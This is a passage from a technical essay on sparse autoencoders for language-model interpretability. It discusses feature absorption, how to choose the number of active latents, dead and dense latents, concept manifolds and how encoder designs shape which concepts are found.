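with separate latents. With absorption, the general latent is active in only 20% of items, so the total is $H(0.20) + H(0.05) \approx 1.01$ bits. A code that exploits the dependence between the latents needs about 0.99 bits in either case, because both pairs of latents contain the same information. Better coding can therefore remove the advantage of absorption, but it doesn't make separate latents cheaper.

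Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature separately. This counts against absorption, because nobody can correctly describe a latent for "starts with S, except 'short'" without knowing about the latent for "short". Their proposal treats sparsity as a tool rather than a goal, since a sparse code is better only if it gives a shorter description that people can understand piece by piece.

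In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) object that the method requires the SAEs it compares to have similar reconstruction error. At a fixed dictionary length, changing L0 also changes the reconstruction error, so the method can't be used to choose L0.

### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE's L0 has a correct value, which depends on how many features are present in the activations, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 mixes features. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, lowering it for a simpler code or raising it for a more accurate one.

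For example, suppose an SAE can use only one latent per item. In 80% of the items where the latent for feature A is active, only A is present, and in the other 20% an otherwise rare feature B is present too. The two features have length 1 and point in perpendicular directions. If the latent's direction tilts from A towards B by an angle $\theta$, the average squared error is

$$0.8 \sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

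A latent that points along A has an error of 0.20, because it cannot reconstruct B. Tilting it by about 13 degrees, to (0.97, 0.23), lowers the error to 0.15. The best latent for reconstruction therefore contains some of B, even though most of the items that activate it lack B.

The paper's first simulation has five features, of which two are active on average. One feature tends to occur with each of the other four. The researchers started an SAE at the correct solution but limited it to an average of 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each came to include some of the first feature. When the researchers made the correlations negative, those latents came to include a negative amount of it. Similarly, a latent for French poetry could include a negative amount of Harry Potter, because the two subjects rarely occur together.

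A larger simulation had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all of them. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. That last SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would have favoured the incorrect SAE over the true features.

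### Choosing L0 by another criterion

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking for the L0 at which the decoder directions are least alike, because latents that mix the same features have more similar directions. For $h$ latents with directions $d_i$, they calculate

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|.$$

In the simulation with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents were also best at identifying known concepts at about that L0, across more than 100 tests. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the authors conclude that most are too sparse.

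This reply treats sparsity as a setting to estimate rather than maximize. Balagansky and colleagues' ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B had better readability scores with 32 active latents than with 128, although both values are below 200. Sparser latents may therefore be easier to describe while matching the model's features less well. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different dictionary lengths and may have used different layers.

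The proposed measure is better at ruling out L0 values that are far too low than at finding the best one, because on one layer of Gemma-2-2B it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. A single L0 may not suit every latent. With 750 active latents, some seemed less mixed and others more mixed. In the first-letter tests, rare letters such as Z did best with the sparsest SAEs, while other letters did best at an L0 of about 30 to 50.

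Starting training with too many active latents also works better than starting with too few. In the larger simulation, an SAE that started with an L0 of 20 learned the correct features after the researchers lowered its L0 to 11, but one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents after they raised it to 11.

### Unused latents under strong sparsity

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, studied a different kind of failure in small image models. During training, they reduced the number of active latents from 500 to 50, out of 8,192. The table shows the share of dead latents.

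| Images | 500 active | 50 active | L1 penalty instead of a fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: simple black-and-white shapes | 1.2% | 34.4% | 41.7% |
| Shapes3D: coloured objects in a room | 4.8% | 62.7% | 90.6% |

Training for another 100 passes through the data at the final sparsity revived none of the dead latents for dSprites and about 3% of those for Shapes3D. Roy et al. call this a collapse of interpretability and a fundamental limit.

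The evidence is too narrow for such a general claim. Both data sets consist of artificial images that vary in only five or six ways, such as shape, size and colour. The researchers trained the image model together with the SAE and did not test a language model. Fifty active latents out of 8,192 is about 0.6%, a common level of sparsity in SAEs for language models. Dead latents waste space but do not mislead anyone, and 8,192 latents may be far more than such simple images need. The study does show that a target for the number of active latents can leave much of a dictionary unused.

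### Information that is present almost everywhere

Some information in a language model may not be sparse. Every token has a position in the text, and every sentence is formal or informal to some degree. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and 50 active per token, a latent active on every token adds over 300 times as much to L0 as the average latent, so it must contribute much more to the reconstruction to be worth having.

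SAEs still learn some dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun and colleagues investigated whether these are faults of training. They found that dense latents often come in pairs with opposite directions, like the split of temperature into "hot" and "cold". When they removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned few dense latents, which suggests that the dense information comes from the language model itself. Some of the latents tracked position in the text, and others tracked parts of speech or the model's uncertainty about the next token.

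A defender of sparse codes could reply that most features are still sparse, and that an SAE could represent the rest with a few extra dimensions that have no sparsity penalty. This seems reasonable, but it makes sparsity a tool for one kind of information instead of a requirement for the whole code. It also complicates the search for a correct L0, because counting active features makes less sense for a property that every token has to some degree.

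### Features that form curves and surfaces

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives evidence that some concepts take a more complicated form than a single direction. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for days of the week lie roughly on a circle and those for colours on a curved surface. Such a shape is called a manifold, and nearby points on it have similar meanings. When the researchers gradually moved activations from the typical position of one value to that of another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

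An idealized example shows how sparsity affects the way a sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the days of the week. The seven days are evenly spaced on a circle in two dimensions, starting with Monday at (1, 0). The table compares two non-negative codes that can reconstruct all seven points exactly.

| Code | Latents | Average number active |
|---|---|---|
| Shared directions: right, left, up and down | 4 | 1.86 |
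| One latent for each day | 7 | 1 |

If the days of the week share directions, Monday needs one latent and every other day needs two. A code with one latent per day is sparser, and its latents have obvious names, but only the decoder directions show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. For a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, the boundaries between latents would also be somewhat arbitrary.

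The paper calls the first kind of code "capture" and the second "tiling". In real SAEs, it mostly finds a fragmented mixture of the two, called "dilution", in which many latents overlap and no small group describes the whole shape. On artificial data made from known manifolds, capture was best with about four active latents and got worse with either fewer or more, so greater sparsity doesn't always make a manifold easier to recover.

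Manifolds could also help explain why SAEs trained from different starting points find different latents, since there are many equally good ways to divide up a circle. And they could explain why changing a single latent often has unreliable effects on a model. Moving an activation in a straight line can take it off the curve, to a point that doesn't correspond to any value of the concept.

The reply is that a good reconstruction preserves the shape, even if no single latent shows it. The researchers looked for groups of latents that tend to be active together or exclude each other, and on the artificial data these groups matched the original manifolds. In this approach, a sparse code is a first step towards finding a shape, and researchers interpret groups of latents rather than single ones.

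### Each design finds the geometry it assumes

The design of the encoder also limits which concepts an SAE can isolate. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the conditions for three common designs in *Projecting Assumptions*.

| Design | What it assumes about concepts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others | Concepts that need a curved boundary |
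| TopK | Concepts differ in direction, and all need the same number of dimensions | Concepts that need different numbers of dimensions |

A ReLU latent is active whenever a weighted sum of the activation's components exceeds a threshold. Suppose cold, lukewarm and hot are successive points on a line in activation space. One latent can be active for everything above cold and another for everything below hot, but no single ReLU latent can be active only for lukewarm. A reader would have to notice that both latents are active for lukewarm.

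In a TopK SAE, whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents. This allows more complicated boundaries if the concepts differ in direction. But the number of active latents, $k$, is the same for every input. If one concept needs one dimension and another needs two, $k = 1$ is too small for the second, while $k = 2$ can activate an unnecessary latent for the first.

Hindupur and colleagues report that the standard designs missed concepts that broke these assumptions, both in artificial data and in real model activations. Two SAEs can therefore be similarly sparse and accurate but reveal different concepts. The researchers also built a design, SpaDE, that allows curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions, and it found concepts the others had missed.

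This solution treats sparsity as one of several assumptions that researchers must match to the data. They would need to know something about how a model arranges its concepts before choosing an SAE, but they use SAEs largely because they don't know this yet.
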